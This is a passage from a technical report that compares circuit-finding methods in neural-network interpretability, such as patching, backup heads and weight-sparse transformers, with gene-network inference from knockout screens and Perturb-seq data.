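In this example, the researcher knows what each neuron does. The ambiguity appears only when they ask which group of neurons is the circuit. Listing each neuron's effect separately would avoid this ambiguity, at least where the effects are additive.

### Any algorithm in any network

The interchange test also depends on how the researcher translates activations into an algorithm's variables. Most studies allow only linear translations, such as reading a variable from one direction in the space of activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that without such a restriction, and under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task will match any network that performs the task, so the researcher learns almost nothing from the test.

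The reason lies in two of the assumptions, which are that different inputs always produce different activations and that every layer has some state that leads to each possible output. A sufficiently complex translation can then identify the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's variable, and pick a state that gives the desired answer, so the translation does the computing that the researcher attributes to the network.

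Sutter and colleagues confirmed this on the task with Mary and John. Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, the order of the names. With a nonlinear translation, it perfectly matched Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. With a linear translation, the match in the largest model improved roughly as the model learned the task. In a simpler network that compared pairs of inputs, linear translations found the intermediate results easily in the early layers but not in the third. Nonlinear translations found them in every layer, so the results no longer suggested where the computation happened.

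New data can expose some of these false matches. The translation for the Mary and John task worked on new prompts with familiar names but failed on prompts with names that were absent from the training prompts. A useful test therefore has to change something that the translation could have memorised.

### What counts as a node

Interpretability researchers also disagree about what a network's basic units are. Sutter and colleagues describe three views, in which a network stores information in individual neurons, in linear directions that can involve many neurons, or in nonlinear patterns. Many researchers hold the second view and train sparse autoencoders, which rewrite the activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as these features,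 which weakens one of the main reasons for learning features.

The choice of nodes can even turn a cascade into a direct edge. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a toy model with known wiring, where the transcoders replaced chains of several steps with sums of single steps that gave the same output. In the earlier cascade, where B = 2A and C = 3B, a learned feature could read A and write 6A to C. Its predictions would be perfect, but B would be missing from the graph, and edge patching on that graph would precisely measure an A-to-C edge that the model does not have.

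The same thing happens in biology when an RNA study misses a small molecule between two genes. The biologist may be unable to measure that molecule. The interpretability researcher has recorded B and could check it, but would first have to suspect that the features left something out.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that researchers must fix the variables used to express two interpretations before comparing them. If they can choose any variables, two networks with the same outputs count as having the same mechanism, so the comparison shows nothing about their internal workings.

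### Restricting, using or listing the explanations

One response is to allow fewer explanations. Sutter and colleagues suggest using linear translations when there is reason to believe the network encodes the relevant information linearly. This is an assumption about the network, much as a biologist assumes linear effects to calculate an edge's strength, and there is evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly. Preferring the simplest explanation does not always remove the ambiguity either, because if two identical heads can each do a job, there are two equally small circuits.

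Another response is to stop asking for a unique explanation and require only that an explanation predict or control the model's behaviour. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe a system in different terms but always make the same predictions. Two circuits that agree on the test prompts, however, may disagree on new ones. Someone who needs to know how a model will behave in an unfamiliar situation would then have to find out which circuit predicts it correctly.

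*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends reporting all the surviving explanations, or a range of them, instead of picking one. This is similar to putting upper and lower bounds on a gene network. It is practical only if researchers can describe the surviving set, but Mahale disagrees with Makou and colleagues about whether the circuits in that set are interchangeable.

The paper also distinguishes two sources of ambiguity that need different remedies. Researchers should restrict the explanations when a method can fit too many kinds to the same data, and run more varied interventions when the network itself has several pathways that can each produce the behaviour. Asking a narrower question cannot reduce the number of perfect explanations, because an explanation that is correct on all the questions is also correct on any subset of them. Full access is a real advantage when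 choosing between two circuits, because researchers can carry out any intervention for which the circuits make different predictions.

### Training networks with fewer connections

Unlike biologists, interpretability researchers can also train a new network that is easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this by setting all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. The nodes in their circuits are individual neurons and channels, and the edges are the remaining weights. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* explains that this approach ensures that interactions are sparse and leaves no interference weights.

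They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every other node was fixed at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with the same overall loss. Removing a circuit from the intact model severely damaged the model's performance on that task.

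One circuit uses 12 nodes and 9 edges to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, while another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark. The circuit's four main components have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, so a researcher could trace them all.

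Another circuit led to a successful prediction. The model averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text and uses the result to close a list with one bracket or two. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list should dilute the average and make the model treat a nested list as a flat one. The complete model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable, and they do not expect such models ever to match the most capable ones. Instead, they have begun to train sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with "bridges" that translate between the activations of the two. When they changed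 the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect.

Other researchers have looked for ways to get sparse circuits with less compute. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) starts from trained models of up to seven billion parameters and removes all but about 0.4% of the connections that attention makes between tokens, without increasing the loss. Circuits for particular tasks then had up to 100 times fewer edges. The method leaves the other weights dense, so it does not make individual neurons easier to interpret in the way weight sparsity does. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many single weights in weight-sparse models have a recognisable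 function, unlike in dense models. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), 14 of 15 circuits from a model trained on children's stories reached a faithfulness of 0.95 with at most 50 neurons, and the median was 12.

A small, readable circuit can still be the wrong one. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the OpenAI experiments on English text and again found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. Drori then tried a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The pruning method found a circuit that did this with over 95% accuracy. It had about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for a real task, choosing between "he" and "she". In other circuits, some nodes did something different after pruning than in the full model. Drori set the removed nodes to zero rather than their averages,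 which gave smaller circuits but may have made these problems worse.

Another of Drori's tests recreates the problem of the cascade and the feed-forward loop. The model had to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Rita urged" with a pronoun referring to the first person named. The prompts used for pruning always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could either match the gender of the first name or choose the opposite gender to the second. Both rules always gave the right answer. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and it often found only the second rule. Prompts with two men or two women distinguish the rules, because the second rule then always gives the wrong pronoun. The full model was right on 81% of those prompts, so it could not have been relying on the second rule.

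## What does disabling one part at a time miss?

A knockout screen or a circuit search usually disables one part at a time and ranks the parts by how much the result changes. This ranking can be badly wrong if two parts can do the same job, or if each is useless without the other.

Suppose components A and B both feed C, which is 1 when the model gives the right answer. C needs at least one of them if they form an OR gate, and both of them if they form an AND gate:

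| | C with an OR gate | C with an AND gate |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both work | 1 | 1 |
| Only one of them works | 1 | 0 |
| Neither works | 0 | 0 |

Removing either A or B alone from the working OR gate leaves C unchanged. A researcher who tests them separately would conclude that neither matters, although C depends entirely on the pair. In the AND gate, removing either one takes C from 1 to 0, so each looks fully responsible. The two effects add up to 2, although C can only fall by 1.

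The answers reverse if the researcher starts with both parts broken and restores one. Restoring A or B alone repairs the OR gate but does nothing for the AND gate. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) compares the two tests on the same gates. Removal, or "noising", finds every part of an AND gate in one pass, and restoration, or "denoising", finds every part of an OR gate. The two tests agree only if the parts add, as in C = A + B.

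### Genes that cover for each other

Cells contain many OR gates. *Genetic compensation*, a review of how organisms tolerate mutations, explains that losing a gene may have no visible effect if another gene has overlapping functions and is active in the same places. In yeast, only about 20% of the roughly 6,000 genes are essential for life under standard laboratory conditions, according to *TheCellMap.org* (Usaj, Tan and colleagues, 2017).

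Redundancy can also hide edges in a gene network. *Functional redundancy of transcription factors* discusses a comparison of two large yeast datasets, one showing where transcription factors bind and the other showing which genes respond when a factor is missing. Only 3% of the genes that a factor binds near changed their expression after its knockout, whereas computational studies had estimated that the factor regulates about 60% of them. The paper attributes most of the gap to other factors that do the same job. Some of the gap could instead come from binding that has no effect or from noise that hides weak responses.

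In these cases the backup is already active before the knockout, but a cell can also compensate by raising the activity of another gene after the loss. The zebrafish gene *actc1b* encodes a form of actin, a protein that muscles need. *Genetic compensation triggered by actin mutation prevents the muscle damage* reports that fish with a mutation in this gene make more of a related actin from the gene *actc1a*, which protects their muscles. A knockdown with a morpholino, a synthetic molecule that blocks a gene's RNA, does not trigger this response. An inference method would therefore probably add a repressing edge from *actc1b* to *actc1a* if it used data from a knockout screen, but would have no reason to add it from a knockdown screen.

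Knockouts and knockdowns can disagree for other reasons. *Genotype to Phenotype* describes a project that produced more than twenty zebrafish mutants for genes involved in blood vessels. Ten lacked the expected defects, and only three had lymphatic defects like those seen after knockdowns. The researchers suspected that morpholinos often disturb genes other than their target. But *Fine-Tuning Amyloid Precursor Protein Expression through Nonsense-Mediated mRNA Decay* ruled out that explanation for another zebrafish gene, *appb*, whose mutants also have milder defects than knockdown fish. Biologists therefore have to investigate each disagreement separately.

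### Disabling yeast genes in pairs

The most direct way to find a backup is to disable two genes together. In *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*, Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues (2016) did this with roughly 90% of yeast genes. They built about 23 million double mutants and measured the fitness of each by the size of its colony. For essential genes, which yeast cannot survive without, they used versions that partly fail at higher temperatures.

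The interaction score compares a double mutant with what the two single mutants predict. Usaj and colleagues explain that the prediction for yeast is usually the product of the single-mutant fitnesses:

ε = f_AB − f_A × f_B

On this scale, normal yeast has a fitness of 1. If losing gene A reduces fitness to 0.8 and losing gene B reduces it to 0.5, the expected fitness without both is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. A double mutant with a fitness of 0.1 then has a score of 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3, which is a negative interaction, while a fitness of 0.5 gives a score of +0.1, a positive interaction.

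Two genes that back each other up perfectly in an essential job would score −1, because each single mutant is healthy and the double mutant dies. Biologists call this synthetic lethality. An AND gate gives a positive score. Suppose two proteins form a complex, and losing either one breaks the complex and halves fitness. Losing both does no further damage, so the score is 0.5 − (0.5 × 0.5) = +0.25.

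Costanzo and colleagues found about 550,000 negative and 350,000 positive interactions, counting only scores that were statistically significant and differed from zero by more than 0.08 (their intermediate threshold). These interactions made up 3.9% of the double mutants, so most random pairs of genes behave independently, at least for growth under standard conditions. The average gene had about 100 negative and 65 positive interactions, and essential genes had about five times as many as other genes. About 1,000 genes had few interactions, though some of these might have more in a different environment.

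Fitness alone doesn't show which genes a pair of transcription factors regulates. Sameith, Amini and colleagues (2015), in *A high-resolution gene expression atlas of epistasis between gene-specific transcription factors*, used gene expression to study 72 such pairs in yeast. Expression data can reveal which genes respond differently to losing both factors than expected from losing each one alone.

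### Backup heads in GPT-2

Neural networks have backups too, such as the heads in GPT-2 small that take over when name movers are disabled. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues called this kind of behaviour the Hydra effect, and in 2024 Rushing and Nanda studied it as self-repair. It differs from compensation in zebrafish because the network's weights stay the same, and later components give a different output only because their input has changed.

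Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured how much this affects patching. For each component, they compared the model's score Y in four runs: the clean run, the counterfactual run, the clean run with the component's counterfactual value, and the counterfactual run with its clean value. They define the interaction between the component and the rest of the model as

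interaction = Y(clean) − Y(component restored) − Y(component removed) + Y(counterfactual)

The interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for a part of the OR gate and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 for a part of the AND gate. In general, the effect of removing a component equals the effect of restoring it plus the interaction.

They applied this to all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, using 1,000 pairs of prompts in which the counterfactual replaced Mary and John with three unrelated names:

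| | Rank by removal | Rank by restoration |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover (head 9, layer 9) | 12 | 1 |
| Four backup heads that act like name movers | 15 to 128 | 4 to 12 |
| Nine heads that help detect the repeated name | 2 to 26 | 19 to 139 |

Restoring the name mover raises the logit difference by 2.58, while removing it lowers it by only 0.29. Removal therefore underestimates the importance of heads that back each other up, as expected for an OR gate. But ranking heads by the effect of restoring them would miss most of those that detect the repeated name. Their output is useful only if later heads can also find "Mary" and "John", and the counterfactual prompt contains neither name.

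A negative interaction doesn't show which other heads a component can replace. Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested this by disabling the name movers and again measuring the effect of removing each backup head. For three of the four in the table, the effect hardly changed. Head 2 in layer 10 was a much better example of a backup, even though it had almost no interaction with the model as a whole. Its removal effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 once the name movers were disabled. Head 2 in layer 11 went from harming the task to helping it.

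Interactions also affect whole circuits. Ablating the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit add 1.44 to the logit difference while the circuit works, but shift it by 1.08 toward the wrong name once the circuit is ablated. Measuring the circuit only by removing it would include this harm in the circuit's apparent importance.

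### Sorting edges into gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) classifies edges by which of the two tests finds them. It finds one circuit by removal and another of about the same size by restoration. Edges found only by removal belong to AND gates, edges found only by restoration belong to OR gates, and edges found by both belong to "ADDER" gates, whose inputs add together. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), which studies models undergoing further training, uses the same classification.

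To check the labels, they removed one or two edges into the same component of GPT-2 small. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two ADDER edges did much more damage than removing one. Removing a single OR edge had little effect, but this follows largely from how they had chosen those edges. In the circuit for the Mary and John task, OR gates mostly joined heads with the same function, while AND gates often joined heads with different functions.

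OR gates also explain some of the instability in circuit discovery. The edge that ACDC keeps from an OR gate depends on the order of testing, and the edge that edge pruning keeps depends on the random starting values. EAP can miss both edges. Chen, Yang and colleagues combined removal and restoration in a single search and repeated it with 30 random seeds. For edge-pruning circuits of 1,000 edges on the Mary and John task, two runs differed by about 90 fewer edges on average, compared with a reduction of about 22 for ACDC.

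Removing the combined circuits from the model did more damage than removing the usual ones, but the combined circuits were no more faithful. The standard faithfulness test therefore doesn't detect when a circuit lacks its backups. The classification also doesn't show how common backups are, because ACDC found nearly equal numbers of the three kinds of edge, while edge pruning found mostly ADDER edges. The method can also misclassify ADDER edges as AND edges if the removal circuit is much larger than the restoration circuit.

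Some heads fit none of the three gates. For example, head 7 in layer 10 normally lowers the logit difference but raises it once the name movers are disabled.

### How far effects are from adding up

A cheap way to detect interactions is to compare the effect of disabling several parts together with the sum of their separate effects. Kendiukhov did this in models trained on gene expression in single cells. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) defines the gap as

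R = total effect − sum of the single-component effects

and subtracts 1.96 standard errors from its size to allow for noise. If the total effect is 1.0, the single effects add up to 0.2 and the standard error is 0.03, at least 0.74 of the total effect remains unexplained. The gap was larger than noise could explain in 10 of 16 comparisons, and the median lower bound was 72.5% of the total effect. At most 6.7% of the rankings between two components were certain to survive a correction for interactions.

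Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, then tested learned features in one of these models, Geneformer. Ablating two related features together had 74% of the sum of their separate effects, and ablating three had 59%. In the three-way tests, 4,703 of 5,000 effects on later features were smaller than the sum and only 7 were larger.

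Kendiukhov interprets this as redundancy and concludes that the model has no gates that need several features at once, but the OR and AND examples suggest a different reading. If two features were backups for each other, ablating both would do more damage than the sum of the separate ablations. An AND gate produces a joint effect smaller than that sum, because the first ablation already breaks it. The joint effect could also be smaller if one ablation is enough to switch a later feature off completely. The measurements therefore show strong interactions but are weak evidence for backups. They also cover only eight groups of three features, seven of them from within a single biological pathway.

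The size of the problem varies between models. Vaidvanathan and colleagues examined 129 small transformers that researchers had compiled from known programs to test circuit-finding methods, and 99 had practically no interactions between parts. A method that does well on such models may do much worse on a trained language model.

### Choosing which pairs to test

The number of tests needed to cover every pair grows quickly, because n parts form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Researchers can easily test the 10,296 pairs formed by the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, but its 32,491 edges form about 528 million pairs. Experiments in cells need several tests per pair, because researchers target each gene with several reagents in case one fails. *Comprehensive interrogation of synthetic lethality in the DNA damage response* covers 548 human genes, which form 149,878 pairs, but its library required 697,233 combinations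 of the RNA guides that target them.

Testing two parts together can be worth the extra work. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) examined pairs of attention-layer outputs in GPT-2 small and two larger Qwen models. For each pair, the researchers constructed two possible mechanisms that were hard to distinguish by patching one output at a time. In 28 of 38 groups of tests, patching both outputs always made the squared difference between the mechanisms' predictions at least ten times larger. This shows that joint patching is good at revealing interactions, but it doesn't show how often real models have them.

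In some systems, interactions between pairs of parts are enough to predict most of the effect of disabling several parts together. *Structure is not mechanism* (2026) studied ten influential rows of weights in DNABERT-2, a model trained on DNA sequences, and tried to predict the effect of disabling several rows at once. Adding up the rows' separate effects had no predictive value. An additive model fitted to joint tests explained 52% of the variation in new tests, and including interactions between the 45 pairs of rows raised this to 89%. But a part with two or more backups can look unimportant in every pairwise test. Costanzo and colleagues found unusually few interactions among one family of yeast transporters, probably because its many members can replace each other.

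Researchers can avoid testing most pairs by choosing those likely to interact. In yeast, half of the pairs of essential genes whose proteins bind each other have a negative interaction. *Functional modules predict cancer-relevant genetic interactions in mammalian cells* (Lin, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2025) used such patterns to predict groups of human genes that would interact often. The team tested all pairs within two groups in eight cancer cell lines and found hundreds of interactions. If 1,000 genes fall into ten equal groups, testing only within groups reduces the number of pairs from 499,500 to 49,500. However, this may miss genes that back each other up but belong to different groups. Costanzo and colleagues found many negative interactions between nonessential genes from different biological processes.

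The same strategy should work for neural circuits if researchers already know what some heads do. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by disabling the name movers as a group, which took one joint ablation instead of thousands of pairwise tests. For an unfamiliar circuit, a reasonable first step is to run both the removal and restoration tests on every component, which only doubles the number of tests. Components on which the two tests disagree are good candidates for joint ablation. This method would still have missed head 2 in layer 10, whose overall interaction was close to zero.

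Another approach is to give each part a share of the joint effect. The Shapley value, which *Systematic Evaluation* uses as its reference, averages a part's effect over every order in which the parts could be removed. A and B each get 0.5 in both the OR gate and the AND gate, so neither looks useless and their shares add up to the total. But these shares don't distinguish the two gates, and calculating them exactly for n parts requires testing up to 2ⁿ combinations.

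### States the system never meets

An ablation can also put a model into a state that no input would produce. Suppose a component outputs +1 for plural nouns and −1 for singular ones. Replacing its output with the average gives 0, which the component never outputs for either kind of noun, so later components may respond in ways that have nothing to do with grammar. Vaidvanathan and colleagues note this problem with the average activations Wang and colleagues used, and use values from real prompts instead. The resulting state is still unnatural, because one head carries information about Alice and Tom while the rest of the model processes Mary and John.

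A severe knockout may do something similar to a cell. Costanzo and colleagues found that the more a mutation slowed growth, the more interactions the gene tended to have. Most positive interactions joined genes with unrelated functions and reflected general problems with cell division or protein upkeep. Some of these interactions may therefore reflect how a sick cell behaves more than how the two genes work together in a healthy one.

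Smaller disturbances reduce interactions. If C = A × B and both inputs are 1, removing each input has an effect of 1, and so does removing both, which leaves an interaction of size 1. Lowering each input by 10% has separate effects of 0.1 and a joint effect of 0.19, so the interaction is only 0.01. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove a general version of this for patching:

|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × K

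Here δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, δ_B is the change in everything that bypasses the component, and K is the largest curvature of the score between the four runs. If the prompts are nearly the same, both changes are small, so the interaction must be small too.

The choice of counterfactual therefore strongly affects the results. For subject–verb agreement, where the two prompts differ in one word, the rankings by removal and by restoration correlated at 0.996 in GPT-2 small. On the task with Mary and John, the correlation was 0.919 when the counterfactual swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used three new ones. With three new names in the larger GPT-2 medium, it fell to 0.15.

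Choosing similar prompts to avoid interactions can hide part of the circuit. When the names were swapped, ranking heads by the effect of removing each one left all four induction heads out of the top 26. One of them, head 5 in layer 5, had ranked second when three new names were used instead. Induction heads detect repetition, and both prompts in the swapped pair repeat a name, so patching between them barely changes what these heads contribute.

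## Did thousands of gene perturbations solve the problem?

Biologists used to have data from few direct perturbations. DREAM5's yeast data, for example, included three. Since 2022, they have had data from a screen that targeted every active gene in a human cell line. The screen has helped them work out what many genes do, but the networks they infer from it are still unreliable.

### How Perturb-seq works

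Perturb-seq tests thousands of genes in a single pool of cells. Researchers use a virus to deliver guide RNAs, short molecules that lead a CRISPR protein to a particular gene. Ideally, each cell receives guides for only one gene. In the version called CRISPR interference, the protein represses the gene (a knockdown) without cutting the DNA. About a week later, the researchers sequence each cell's RNA. From the sequences they can tell which guide the cell received and how active its genes are, so they don't have to keep the cells apart.

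*Mapping information-rich genotype-phenotype landscapes with genome-scale Perturb-seq* (Replogle, Saunders and colleagues, 2022) describes the first screens on this scale. The first screen targeted 9,866 genes and the second targeted 2,057 essential genes, both in K562, a line of leukaemia cells. A third screen used RPE1, a line of non-cancerous retinal cells. Together the screens produced over 2.5 million usable cells, with a median of just over 100 per perturbation. The typical knockdown removed 85.5% of the target gene's RNA in K562 and 91.6% in RPE1. In the larger K562 screen, 31.1% of the perturbations measurably changed the cells' overall expression, compared with 1.9% of control guides.

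The data were very good for grouping genes by function. Separately knocking down two members of the same protein complex usually had similar effects, with a median correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.10 for all pairs of genes. Ten poorly understood genes had effects like those of known ribosome genes, and follow-up experiments confirmed that losing nine of the ten disrupts ribosome production. Grouping genes this way requires only their total effects, because two genes that serve the same complex will disturb the same targets whether or not they act on them directly. Drawing a network also requires separating direct from indirect effects.

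A network may also apply to only one type of cell. Responses to the same perturbation had a median correlation of 0.50 between the two K562 screens, but only 0.23 between K562 and RPE1 cells.

### Enough data in theory

In principle, a screen that perturbs every gene can determine the whole network. *Causal Network Discovery from Interventional Count Data with Latent Linear DAGs* (Zhang and Li, 2026) proves this for linear networks without cycles, provided that each gene has at least one effective perturbation that alters only how that gene is regulated. The proof allows for hidden factors that influence several genes.

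The calculation resembles modular response analysis. In the feed-forward loop from the start of this report, A has a total effect of 7 on C, and 6 of that passes through B, so the direct effect is 1. If noise lowers the measured total effect by 10%, to 6.3, the estimated direct effect drops to 0.3. A 15% drop would make the estimate slightly negative.

Errors of that size are common in single-cell data. Sequencing captures only part of a cell's RNA, so each measurement is a small whole number of reads. If a gene yields 0.2 reads per cell on average, about 82% of cells will show none. A hundred cells will yield about 20 reads, with a typical random error of 4.5. A 20% fall in the gene's expression removes four reads, which would be hard to distinguish from random error. Zhang and Li add that the number of reads also varies between cells and batches, and that most existing methods for perturbation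 data assume continuous measurements instead of counts.

Researchers can reduce the noise by averaging over cells and analyzing fewer genes. *Large-scale causal discovery using interventional data sheds light on gene network structure* (Brown, Tokolyi and colleagues, 2025) inferred a network for 788 genes, about 8% of those targeted in the genome-wide screen, from that screen's data.

### CausalBench

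CausalBench, a benchmark published in 2025, tests inference methods on Perturb-seq data from K562 and RPE1 cells, including more than 200,000 measurements from perturbed cells. Nobody knows the true network, so the benchmark uses two kinds of score. The biological scores compare predicted edges with what biologists already know about the genes. The statistical scores use the effects of the perturbations. If a method predicts the edge A→B, the distribution of B's expression should differ between control cells and cells in which A was perturbed, and a larger difference gives a better score. The false omission rate is the share of gene pairs left out of the predicted network that do show an effect. A method that predicts only a few strong edges can score well on the size of the differences, but it will have a worse false omission rate.

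Both statistical scores measure total effects, so in a cascade A→B→C, a method gains credit for predicting the indirect edge A→C and loses credit for omitting it. A method that correctly separated direct from indirect effects could therefore score worse than one that didn't separate them.

On this benchmark, methods that used the perturbations did not significantly outperform methods that used only undisturbed cells. *Livestock Multi‐Omics Integration*, a review of methods for animal genetics, notes that tests on simulated data had suggested the opposite. Seçilmiş and colleagues had also found that methods that used perturbations had a large, though possibly inflated, advantage on the DREAM5 *E. coli* data.

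CausalBench shows that the tested methods made poor use of the perturbations, not that the perturbations were uninformative. *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference* notes that established causal methods, despite their sound theoretical basis, performed worse than empirical approaches developed for the benchmark. Some of those approaches came from a 2023 contest. *The CausalBench Challenge* (Chevalley et al., 2025) reports that the winning entries significantly improved on the earlier methods. However, the entrants worked within the benchmark's framework, so part of the improvement may reflect a better fit to its scores.

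### When causal methods lose their advantage

Real data combine many difficulties, which makes it hard to tell why a method fails. To separate them, *When Does Gene Regulatory Network Inference Break?* (Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) simulated cells from known networks and added one difficulty at a time. In the standard setting, each method received the expression of 25 genes in 800 cells.

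They compared correlation, mutual information and GENIE3 with three causal methods. PC deletes the edge between two genes if their relationship disappears once other genes are taken into account. GES adds edges as long as each one improves the fit enough to justify the extra complexity. NOTEARS estimates all the edge strengths together, with a penalty on their total size and a rule against cycles.

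Under easy conditions, NOTEARS had an AUPR of 0.99, GES 0.94, PC 0.92, GENIE3 0.90, and correlation and mutual information 0.81 each. These scores ignore the direction of the edges. The table shows how much each score changed between the mildest and the most extreme setting of each condition:

| | Correlation | Mutual information | GENIE3 | PC | GES | NOTEARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of readings lost | −0.28 | −0.69 | −0.67 | −0.41 | −0.43 | −0.46 |
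| 16 hidden common causes | −0.21 | −0.22 | −0.25 | −0.28 | −0.25 | −0.34 |
| Half the cells from another network | −0.31 | −0.29 | −0.37 | −0.42 | −0.41 | −0.42 |
| Feedback on about half the edges | −0.18 | −0.19 | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.09 | −0.07 |
| Six times as many edges | −0.41 | −0.40 | −0.34 | −0.36 | −0.27 | −0.05 |
| Edge strengths that drift over time | −0.14 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.20 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
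| 3,200 cells instead of 200 | +0.02 | +0.04 | +0.07 | +0.05 | +0.01 | +0.02 |

The causal methods lost their lead when 80% of the readings were set to zero, with correlation and all three causal methods scoring between 0.51 and 0.53. The six methods also had similar scores when there were hidden common causes or mixed cell types. NOTEARS kept most of its lead when the network was dense or contained feedback. It was also much better at getting directions right. With feedback, about 70% of its predicted edges were correct and 3% were reversed. For correlation, which gives both directions the same score, 23% were correct and 23% were reversed.

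The results for lost readings may not carry over to real cells. According to the study's equations, expression levels are centred on zero, so a lost reading becomes an average one, whereas in a real cell it becomes the lowest possible value. The simulated relationships were also linear, as NOTEARS and GES assume, although a nonlinear version produced similar patterns.

A bigger limitation is that none of the simulated cells had a perturbed gene. The study can therefore help explain why correlation often matches causal methods on undisturbed cells, but not why the perturbations added so little in CausalBench. Perturbations should help most when two genes are correlated only because of a hidden common cause, since knocking down one leaves the other unchanged.

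### Predicting the effects of new perturbations

Some researchers have trained neural networks to predict how cells will respond to perturbations, instead of inferring the regulatory network. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared seven such models with very simple alternatives. Five of the seven were foundation models, which researchers train on data from a large collection of cells and then adapt to a specific task.

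The first test used K562 cells in which researchers had raised the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the other half. The additive baseline simply combines the two single effects on a logarithmic scale:

prediction for A and B = level with A + level with B − normal level

If a gene's level is normally 5, rises to 6 when A is more active and falls to 4.5 when B is, the baseline adds the two changes and predicts 5.5 when both are more active. Every deep model had a substantially larger error than this baseline, which used no data on pairs.

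The additive baseline is hard to beat because genes usually act independently. Only about 4% of the measured responses to perturbing two genes differed clearly from the additive prediction. But none of the models found these exceptions better than a baseline that always predicts normal expression, and they rarely predicted that two genes would strengthen each other's effects.

The second test was to predict the effects of perturbing genes absent from the training data. No deep model consistently beat a linear model, or even a baseline that always predicted the average response to the training perturbations. The best predictions came from a linear model that had learned from perturbations in another cell line. Pretraining on unperturbed cells helped only a little, so the kind of data mattered more than the complexity of the model.

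In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) also found that a simple baseline outperformed the best deep models. *Systema* found that averages performed about as well as established methods across ten datasets.

*Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review, however, considers the question open and cites several benchmarks with measures on which foundation models do better. In *Virtual Cell Models Inflate Perturbation Effect Sizes*, Alwani and Wang fed the predictions of four models into causal discovery algorithms to recover networks. The newest model, STATE, beat a linear regression on control cells, with an F1 score of 0.462, where 1 means that a method finds every real edge and adds no false ones. The three older models did not significantly outperform the regression. One reason is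 that deep models tend to predict similar, widespread responses to different perturbations.

*In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* reports another success. Using its model to fill in the results of missing knockdowns significantly improved the false omission rate of the best CausalBench methods. That rate also counts indirect effects, so the methods may not have found more direct edges.

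The blog post *Gene regulatory network inference is a venus fly trap for quants* (Kernfeld, 2025) is more pessimistic. Kernfeld worked on network inference and then on a large comparison of prediction methods, in which simple baselines also usually performed best. Kernfeld argues that modelling details won't matter until the data are adequate, and urges analysts to study what information their data contain before they design another model. The benefit of pretraining on perturbations supports this view, but STATE's results suggest that better models can still help.

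### Gene networks inside single-cell models

The two fields overlap in scGPT and Geneformer, two foundation models for single cells. Both are transformers whose tokens represent genes instead of words. Some researchers treat strong attention from one gene to another as evidence of a regulatory edge. They can check such edges against Perturb-seq experiments on real cells.

*Systematic Evaluation* tested whether Geneformer's attention could predict which genes respond to each knockdown. It compared attention with correlation and with three simple properties of the responding gene: its average expression, its variance, and how often it goes undetected. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. The K562 figures come from slightly different sets of knockdowns.

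| | K562 | RPE1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two genes | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Attention between the two genes | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Variance of the responding gene | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| All three simple properties | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| All three properties plus attention | 0.895 | 0.942 |

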